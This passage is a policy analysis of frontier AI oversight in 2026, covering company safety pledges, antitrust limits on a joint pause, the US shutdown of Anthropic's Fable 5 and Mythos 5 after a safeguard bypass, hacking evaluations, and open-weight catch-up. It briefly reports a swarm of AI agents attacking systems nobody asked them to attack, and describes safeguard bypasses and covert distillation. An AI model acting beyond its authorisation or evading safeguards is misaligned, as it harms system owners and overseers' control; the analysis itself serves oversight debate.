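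These scores measure written policies, and a company can behave better or worse than its policy. The scoring also involved judgement, and the benchmark came from earlier work by some of the same researchers. Anthropic's 34% is for a policy it replaced two months after the comparison appeared in December 2025. Still, a vague promise is a practical problem even when a company means well, because outsiders can't tell whether the company has broken it.

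### The five questions, put to company boards

| | OpenAI's nonprofit board, 2023 | OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, from October 2025 | Anthropic's Trust, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose it? | Its existing members | The Foundation's board | Anthropic at first, then the trustees |
| What can it see? | What managers told it | Safety processes; its chair can attend company board meetings | Regular briefings, safety goals and Risk Reports |
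| When? | Sometimes after a launch | Before a release, if staff warn it in time | On a regular cycle, and when it asks for a review |
| What can it publish? | Whatever it chose; it said very little | The main conditions require no public report | Anthropic publishes the Risk Reports, with redactions |
| What can it stop? | In law, anything the company did | A release | Nothing directly; it can replace the directors it elects |

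Boards, safety policies and joint pledges could all give overseers more access than any outsider has, because all three have authority over the company's staff. But managers mostly determine what those overseers actually see, and none of the three creates a strong duty to tell the public what they find.

### A proposal to slow down together

Anthropic's reason for dropping its pause implies that the companies should bind themselves jointly. Many of their employees agreed. On 28 July 2026, staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if that became necessary. Within days it had 1,293 signatures, including those of Sutskever and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive (Notebookcheck). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter within hours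 and later paused some training, and that some people in the industry credited the pauses to the letter.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, dated 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued that the industry had to improve its models more slowly. Amodei gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over much of the internet.

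Amodei had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Now an extra year or two might greatly reduce the danger. The plan had three steps:

1. Each company admits outside evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
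3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Antitrust law was an obstacle to the second step. Amodei asked the US government to mediate, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption.

### Why a pause might be illegal

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, had set out the antitrust problem with a joint pause in June. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they treat a few kinds as illegal whatever the justification, and an agreement to limit output is a standard example. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors not to develop or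 sell certain products.

Felstead applies this to a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it, and the other developers pause work on similar models until someone has found a fix. There is little legal risk if each company decides for itself whether to pause, because there is no agreement, but the risk is high if they all sign a contract to pause. The risk is in between if each company separately hires the same auditor, because one company's failed test would still hold back another's product.

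A joint pause can work only with firm commitments, checks and penalties for cheating, but these would also help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement existed. Each company pausing alone carries the least legal risk, but Anthropic says this achieves little.

The companies also cannot count on a court to accept safety as a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about catastrophic risks borne by people outside any transaction, but that a company's lawyers may not want to test this in court. Most of the antitrust problem would disappear if Congress required developers to stop at a given threshold, because they would then be obeying a law rather than making an agreement with each other.

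### The lawsuit and the experts

On 18 September, four people who paid for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California. They claimed that the companies had agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, and that subscribers got less for their money as a result (Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs want to represent subscribers nationwide.

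*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes how the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other leaders' supportive replies as acceptance. Their complaint has no leaked emails or secret witnesses. Three days after the essay, OpenAI's policy chief said the company had begun cooperating with the other two leading labs weeks earlier. The plaintiffs also use the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating.

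Publicly supporting an idea falls short of agreeing to carry it out, and the companies may well win on that point. The suit is still a warning to anyone drafting a more definite pact, because it seeks triple damages based only on what the executives had said in public.

Washington offered little help. Earlier in the year, senators had worked a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies into the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but Congress had enacted nothing by the time of the lawsuit. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for regulation and antitrust exemptions together (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). In October the Trump administration called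 the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* described a request for a much broader exemption than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay.

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published anonymous answers from a panel of antitrust specialists. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies, which can already review a proposed agreement and say whether they would challenge it. One recalled a long history of industries using safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another preferred regulation before release to either an exemption or self-governance. The lawyer Evan Miller thinks the companies have more room to cooperate on safety than the argument over a waiver suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

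Shared safety research and common tests probably fit within existing law, but an enforceable limit on how fast each company may improve its models is much harder to fit. Guidance would only partly help with such a limit, because private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still sue.

### The case for letting companies go first

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, defends self-governance as a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that a safety practice is workable and others copy it to attract staff and customers. When new recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei tells them to say so to the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies soon take more interest in the practice. This is an anecdote from an interested party, but it is consistent with the spread of safety policies from one company in 2023 to twelve by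 2025. According to GovAI, such policies also served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

Developers know things about their models that no legislature does, and they can act in days. Anthropic could promise to admit evaluators the same day Amodei proposed it. No statute required the training pauses of 2026. If a capability spreads within months, rules that companies write for themselves may be the only ones ready in time.

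Commercial interest complicates self-oversight. Amodei concedes that the approach works best for a company that is ahead, and that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed slowing everyone down. A joint slowdown would benefit the leading company even if its fears were sincere. Hanley and Rao (2026) go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and call the request for an exemption a ruse. The evidence does not establish the company's motives, but an overseer with the power to say no could act without knowing them.

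By November Amodei was asking for more than a waiver. His second essay proposes legislation on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and the overall pace of development. Anthropic had begun to adopt parts of this voluntarily, but only a law could bind its competitors or stop Anthropic from changing its mind again.

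## Claude Mythos in 2026: the developer limits access, then the government does

On 7 April 2026, six weeks after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 9 June Anthropic released two successors, one of them to the public. Three days later the US government cut off access to both, and it did not fully lift the restrictions until the end of the month.

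### A model for invited defenders

Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model whose hacking ability came from its skill with code. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes thousands of serious flaws the model found, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon, and it wanted the people who maintain important software to find and fix the flaws first.

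Anthropic called this head start Project Glasswing. Eleven organisations joined at launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and offered up to $100 million of free use.

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and healthcare. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model. Most maintained software so widely used that, by Anthropic's estimate, a major attack on it could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic consulted US officials and its existing partners but chose the new partners itself.

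Anthropic chose partners by how much damage an attack on them would do, which was sensible but left nearly everyone out. About 200 organisations had access, while Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need tools this good. A private company was also deciding which banks and utilities could look for their own weaknesses first. Anthropic seems to have seen the problem, because it suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be better suited to such work.

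### What the British testers found

The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of the model's hacking ability. In the simpler kind, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. No model could complete the expert-level versions before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

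A harder test simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, which the institute estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and completed an average of 22 steps. The next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed another simulation, which involved industrial control systems. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of the model, which the institute tested in May, completed the company attack in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three.

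The simulated networks had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had a way in, but could not say how the model would do against good defences. These findings support Anthropic's caution but don't show that a public release would have been catastrophic. The retest is also a warning to overseers, because a tester who had judged industrial systems safe after testing the April version would have had to retract that judgment about a month later.

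### What the defenders did with the time

Within about two months, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. They scanned their own code, and many also used the model to write fixes and to check new software before releasing it.

Anthropic wrote on 2 June that the bottleneck was now confirming the flaws, telling the software's owners and getting the fixes out, rather than finding them. A flaw stays dangerous until users install the fix, so the figure of 10,000 is a poor measure of how much safer anyone was.

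Seven days before the model's general release, Anthropic wrote that it expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. In the same post, it wrote that a general release would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet developed.

### An executive order, cancelled and then signed

The White House had been working on an executive order that would let it see such models early. On 20 May it invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to President Trump's signing of the order the next afternoon. Lawfare reported that the White House cancelled the signing about three hours before the ceremony. Trump said of the order that he "didn't like certain aspects of it".

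Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and former White House AI czar David Sacks had all spoken to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Their objections seem to have delayed the order but changed little in it. Pompilio (2026) noted in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* that the order Trump signed on 2 June was nearly identical to a draft leaked in May.

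Most of the order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026), concerns the defence of government computers. Its third section is about frontier models, and it gave agencies 60 days to set up a scheme with these parts:

- A classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
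- A voluntary arrangement under which developers give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.
- Cooperation between developers and the government in choosing those partners.

The 30 days come before even a limited release, earlier than most pre-release testing. But the scheme covers only hacking, and because the test is classified, outsiders could not check how the NSA applied it. A developer could also decline to take part without penalty under the order, though Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that doing so might hurt its chances of winning government contracts.

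A final clause says that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or advance permission for releasing AI models. The clause limited only what agencies could do under that section. They kept their powers under other laws, so it did not guarantee that developers could release models without the government's permission.

### Fable 5 goes on sale

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. Among the most important are classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, in the hope that a user who got slightly past them would still be some distance from anything useful to an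 attacker.

Before the launch, the US government, the British institute, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat these safeguards. None found a bypass that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks. Anthropic warned at the launch that no safeguard was perfect. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

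### Friday 12 June

Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of the safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Officials had reason to take the company's warning seriously because Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The White House asked the NSA for help, and the agency said it believed users could remove Fable 5's guardrails, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude* (2026).

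Accounts of the next few hours differ. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat it would not describe. An official said in the same article that the administration had already spent hours trying to get Anthropic to pull the model (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Other officials recalled that Amodei asked for more time and information but would not commit to withdrawing the model, and that Bessent called this a "bad decision" (*Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic*, 2026). Sacks later claimed that Amodei had refused to fix the problem. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything and had seen no details.

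These accounts may differ less than they seem to, because an official who thinks a threat is urgent would take a chief executive's request to see the evidence first as a refusal.

At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those in the United States and on its own staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality on the spot, so it shut off both models for everyone. Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m.

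### The security reason and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use the models. His letter gave no basis for this concern, according to Bloomberg's account in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

Banning foreigners is an odd way to deal with a faulty safeguard. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a British hospital's security team lost it. The ban makes more sense if officials also had another motive. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that they were worried about Chinese access to Mythos itself, although Semafor could not establish which organisation had gained access or how.

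Anthropic responded that night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), saying that the flaw was narrow and the process opaque. The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence. It had seen a report that it believed was behind the order, but said the software flaws in the report were minor and that other public models could also find them. Anthropic argued that applying this standard to every developer would essentially stop new releases across the industry.

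Anthropic later backed this up with tests. Several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to demonstrate how an attacker could exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in the result, but it named the models, and others could repeat the tests. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic had made the same argument by telephone on 12 June, and officials had answered that the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities. The officials published nothing that would let anyone check their claim. On the public evidence, Anthropic has the stronger argument about this particular flaw. It has a weaker answer to the suspicion about Chinese access, which concerned a different model.

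### How the controls came off

Anthropic's engineers met officials almost every day for the next two weeks. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked what evidence the department had, whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and who in the administration could decide to restore access, which a working legal process would already have made clear.

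On 26 June Lutnick first eased the restrictions, letting Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to organisations on a list attached to his letter. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic had chosen the partners itself in April, but a cabinet secretary could now remove any of them. The public still could not use Fable 5, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first, presumably because the government knew who would be using it.

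On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether, and Fable 5 returned the next day. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. Anthropic's own list of commitments was longer:

- Early government access to its most capable models, and to their safeguards, before a broad release.
- Quick notice to officials of any serious bypass or pattern of misuse.
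- Staff and computing power for joint research and government testing.
- Work with other companies on a shared, voluntary security standard.

Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupted more ordinary programming. The Commerce Department's own testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. If that is accurate, the department's specialists thought well of the old safeguards, even though a weakness in them had set off the emergency.

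The commitments go far beyond repairing one flaw. Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an order making early access voluntary. Anthropic now promised that access as it got its products back, and perhaps in order to get them back.

### OpenAI's turn

While the government was still dealing with Anthropic, it asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, first to a small group of government-approved partners. The request came from two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

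OpenAI opened a preview of GPT‑5.6 Sol to about 20 companies on 26 June. Altman told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", Quartz (2026) reported. OpenAI complied, but objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process "keeps the best tools from users", including cyber defenders, and should not become the long-term default. The general release followed on 9 July. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after talks with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

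Acting before a release disrupts customers less. The 13-day wait between GPT-5.6's preview and release had very little effect on OpenAI's customers because nobody had built anything on the model yet, whereas Anthropic's customers had three days to start relying on Fable 5 before losing it. Officials also wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested GPT-5.6, coordination they evidently lacked on 12 June.

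It is harder to say whether OpenAI had a free choice. It had been working with the administration on the GPT-5.6 release since before Anthropic's shutdown. But when the formal request became public, every other AI company had just watched Anthropic lose its best products in an afternoon. After the Anthropic letter, Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* had argued that developers now needed permission to release a frontier model. The handling of GPT-5.6 made that look about right, even though no law required permission.

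### Is using a model an export?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of technology that matters to national security. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately imposes a licence requirement on a single company with immediate effect. The department had sent such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

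According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter rested on two powers. One lets the government impose interim controls on emerging technologies. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in certain countries will get an item. The law firm knew of no precedent for using these powers to cover every foreigner in the world.

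The deeper problem is that Fable 5's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on servers, and users receive text rather than the model. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if existing law already covered it.

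Rozenshtein (2026), however, considers the government's authority at least plausible in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Export rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, which include some tools for cyberattacks. If a model's answer helps someone build one of these tools, the answer itself might be controlled technology. The government could also argue that access gradually becomes a kind of copying through distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers.

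Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds neither argument convincing. Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and did not mention particular answers. As for distillation, programmers can sometimes, with difficulty, reconstruct a finished program's source code, but the export rules do not treat handing over the program as a deemed export, and the same reasoning should apply to a model.

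A control on the weights alone would be easier to defend legally, but Rozenshtein points out that it would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, who might be the people needed to fix the fault.

The critics are probably right, at least about a ban this broad. Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, and Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later. But the weakness of the legal case hardly mattered when the order was issued. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order but obeyed it within five hours, because it would otherwise have risked prosecution while its lawyers argued about the meaning of "export".

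### Was Anthropic singled out?

Anthropic and the administration were already in court. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had labelled it a supply chain risk. After the June letter, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) found it unclear why the controls applied only to Anthropic's models.

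Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reported that Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute and that officials called the controls a last resort. Some evidence supports them. The warning came from one of Anthropic's own investors, and the NSA took it seriously. Two weeks later the government restricted OpenAI too, though by request rather than under the threat of prosecution that Anthropic received.

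The security worry was probably genuine, and the bad relationship made everyone less patient. One official told Fox Business that dealings with the company over the flaw had created a lack of trust. But outsiders can only guess at motives because the department never published a standard. If it had set a threshold in advance, anyone could have asked whether GPT-5.5 crossed it as well. Mayer Brown notes that the export rules already include a category in which the department could list a new technology by its technical features, so every developer would know what was covered.

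### Acting fast without a statute

| | Anthropic, with Mythos Preview | The government, under the 2 June order | The Commerce Department, 12 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose it? | Nobody outside the company | The president | The president, with the Senate's consent; it acted under a 2018 law |
| What can it see? | The whole model | Models that developers agree to share | Amazon's findings and the NSA's review |
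| When? | From training onwards | Up to 30 days before a limited release | Three days after public release |
| What can it publish? | Whatever it likes; it reported flaws and later its selection criteria | The test is classified; it can share results with developers | It did not publish its letter or its evidence |
| What can it stop? | Any use of its own model, but no rival's | Nothing | In practice, all use, on disputed authority |

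There is a good argument for what the government did. The voluntary scheme did not exist yet, since agencies had until 1 August to design it, and Congress could not have passed anything in time. If Amazon had found a bypass that let anyone attack a power grid, a department that could get the model switched off the same day would have been very valuable, and few people would now object to how it was done. No other overseer in this episode could have gotten the model switched off against the developer's wishes.

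A fast decision can be wrong or too broad, and this order had few safeguards against that. It needed no approval from outside the administration to take effect, and it had no expiry date. Lutnick decided whether to impose the controls, which customers could regain access to Mythos 5, and when to lift the controls. A law could have allowed equally fast action with more protection, for example by letting an official suspend a model for a few days but requiring evidence for a longer suspension. While protesting against this order, Anthropic was also asking for a law that would let the government block unsafe releases.

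The haste also hurt allied governments, many of which were already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems and lost access without warning. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, on the danger of being a nation "that can be unplugged overnight". The article also notes that, a week earlier, the administration had told its own agencies to make sure that no company could cut off the United States in this way.

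The switch worked only because the models ran on servers that Anthropic controlled or could cut off. Lutnick's letter did not affect the other models that could find the same flaws, according to Anthropic's tests, and it could not have recalled an open-weight model. Reddie (2026) argues in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that governments are moving from controlling things to controlling who may use them, which requires the companies to vet their customers and watch for misuse.

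Anthropic has continued to decide who gets access to Mythos. When it updated the models on 1 September, it offered Fable 5.1 to everyone and kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). In October it moved the Glasswing partners into a larger programme with three levels of access. Security professionals can now apply instead of waiting for an invitation, and Anthropic decides whether they qualify.

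## How long a leading lab's advantage lasts before others match it

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, fifteen days after Fable 5 went back on sale. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights by 27 July, after which anyone with enough hardware could run K3 and no government could shut it down. Anthropic and the Commerce Department had spent June deciding who could use a dangerous model. Such decisions matter only until another developer builds a similar model and releases its weights.

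### What testers found in Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. Analysts thought it could bring China to within "weeks" of the United States, according to Shen (2026) in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*. Three days after the launch, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because it had run out of computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, sees this shortage as a practical reason to publish the weights, since other companies could then run K3 on their own chips.

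A week after K3 launched, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint test of the model's hacking ability (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). They used ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 24%.

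The gap between the models was wider on the hardest tasks. On 41 tasks involving V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser, K3 never got the browser to run code of its choosing, though its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The strongest comparison models succeeded on an average of 20 tasks, according to TechInformed.

The American lead in July was therefore much longer than a few weeks in hacking, though it may have been short in ordinary paid programming. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged that K3 and Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 could do many of the tasks that had taken Anthropic's annualised revenue past $65 billion. A developer can catch up on the work most customers pay for while staying well behind on the abilities that worry governments most.

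### The gap in months

Testers usually measure the gap by finding an older closed model that scores about the same as the best open-weight one, then counting the months between their releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, used 70 short hacking tasks and some longer simulated attacks on networks. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, four months earlier. On the simulated attacks it only matched Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, seven months earlier.

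Epoch AI, a research organisation, also tracks the gap on an index that combines many tests of general ability. It found an average gap of 8 points since January 2026, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *Open-weight models* lists Epoch AI's other measurements.

| Source | Ability tested | Period or open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | Measured October 2025 | About 3 months |
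| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | Models from January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3, measured October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | Measured September 2026 | About 7 months |

The table does not show a clear trend. AISI found the gap in hacking ability narrowing and Epoch AI found the gap in general ability widening slightly, but they used different tests. A change of a month or two may also depend on which company happened to release a model last.

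The newest result matters most for Anthropic's attempt to limit access to Mythos. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than AISI's earlier ones. Neither model completed the hardest one. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held, while the hacking ability available to anyone had risen.

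In late June only organisations on the Commerce Secretary's list could use Mythos 5. By November anyone could download a Moonshot model that performed about as well on these tests. Moonshot is only one company, but it seems to have caught up slightly sooner than the 6 to 12 months Anthropic forecast in June. The partners who received Mythos Preview in April had a head start of about seven months.

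### Why the real lead may be longer or shorter

These figures count from release dates, but a developer has a model before selling it, sometimes for months, so they understate the time between a capability first existing and others having it. By the time K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, Anthropic had a more capable model.

Other features of the tests make the lead look too long. AISI did not adjust the open-weight models to get their best performance, and it thinks it slightly underestimated them. In the K3 test, the agencies switched off the American models' safeguards, which public users cannot do. For an ordinary criminal, the gap is smaller than the test's 32% against 76%, because the American models would refuse many of the requests. The agencies could run only some of their tests on K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it, so the results have a wide margin of error.

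The length of the lead also depends on which rivals the lab is compared with. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both came out in April 2026, and AISI ranks both among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. Judging by release dates, Anthropic led OpenAI by a few weeks at most. An overseer with authority over Anthropic alone would have had only those weeks to act, while one that also had authority over OpenAI and Google would have had until open-weight developers caught up.

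A published model is of little use to someone who can't afford to run it, but running costs are falling. A long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. For two Chinese open-weight models, AISI estimated the cost at $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

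### How other developers catch up

Competitors do some of their catching up independently. Researchers at different companies read the same papers and change employers, and a lab's release shows its rivals that a result is possible. Export rules can do little about this. The leading labs try to keep their methods secret, which can conflict with oversight. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of keeping confidential details from helping competitors move faster. If Anthropic is right that those details would help competitors, publishing an overseer's full evidence could shorten a leading lab's advantage.

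As training methods improve, a later developer can also reach the same ability with fewer chips than the first one needed. Z.ai says, based on its own comparison, that a new design lets its GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, match models with two to three trillion. Efficiency gains of this kind would weaken any control based on how much hardware a developer has.

A more direct form of copying is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. In July Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build K3. He described an internal platform that kept changing how it accessed American models to avoid detection by their owners. Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026).

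Moonshot had little time to copy from Fable 5, which had been on sale for only three days in June and about two weeks in July before K3's launch. Unless Moonshot had some other access, Fable's answers could have shaped only the last part of K3's training. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain K3's weak hacking scores. That would make sense if the copied answers came from models that refuse to help with hacking.

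The evidence that distillation matters in general is better. Z.ai planned to release a much larger model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. One reason was that American companies had become better at blocking distillation, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A developer can therefore lengthen its lead somewhat by watching its customers more closely.

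A thief who stole a lab's model weights would catch up with it immediately. A stolen model has every ability of the original, and the thief can remove its safeguards, whereas a distilled model learns only from the answers its developer collected. In November the US government formally abolished an export category for AI model weights, which it had created in January 2025 as part of a wider rule it never enforced. Export licensing does not stop theft, so protection against it depends mainly on the labs' own security.

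### The rule on rented chips

A developer that can't buy advanced chips may be able to rent them. The United States bars sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Chinese companies, but a data center in another country could buy them and rent them to a Chinese company over the internet. Kratsios said Moonshot had obtained servers with Blackwell chips and used others in Thailand, probably to train its models. Stan (2026) reported that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the accusation.

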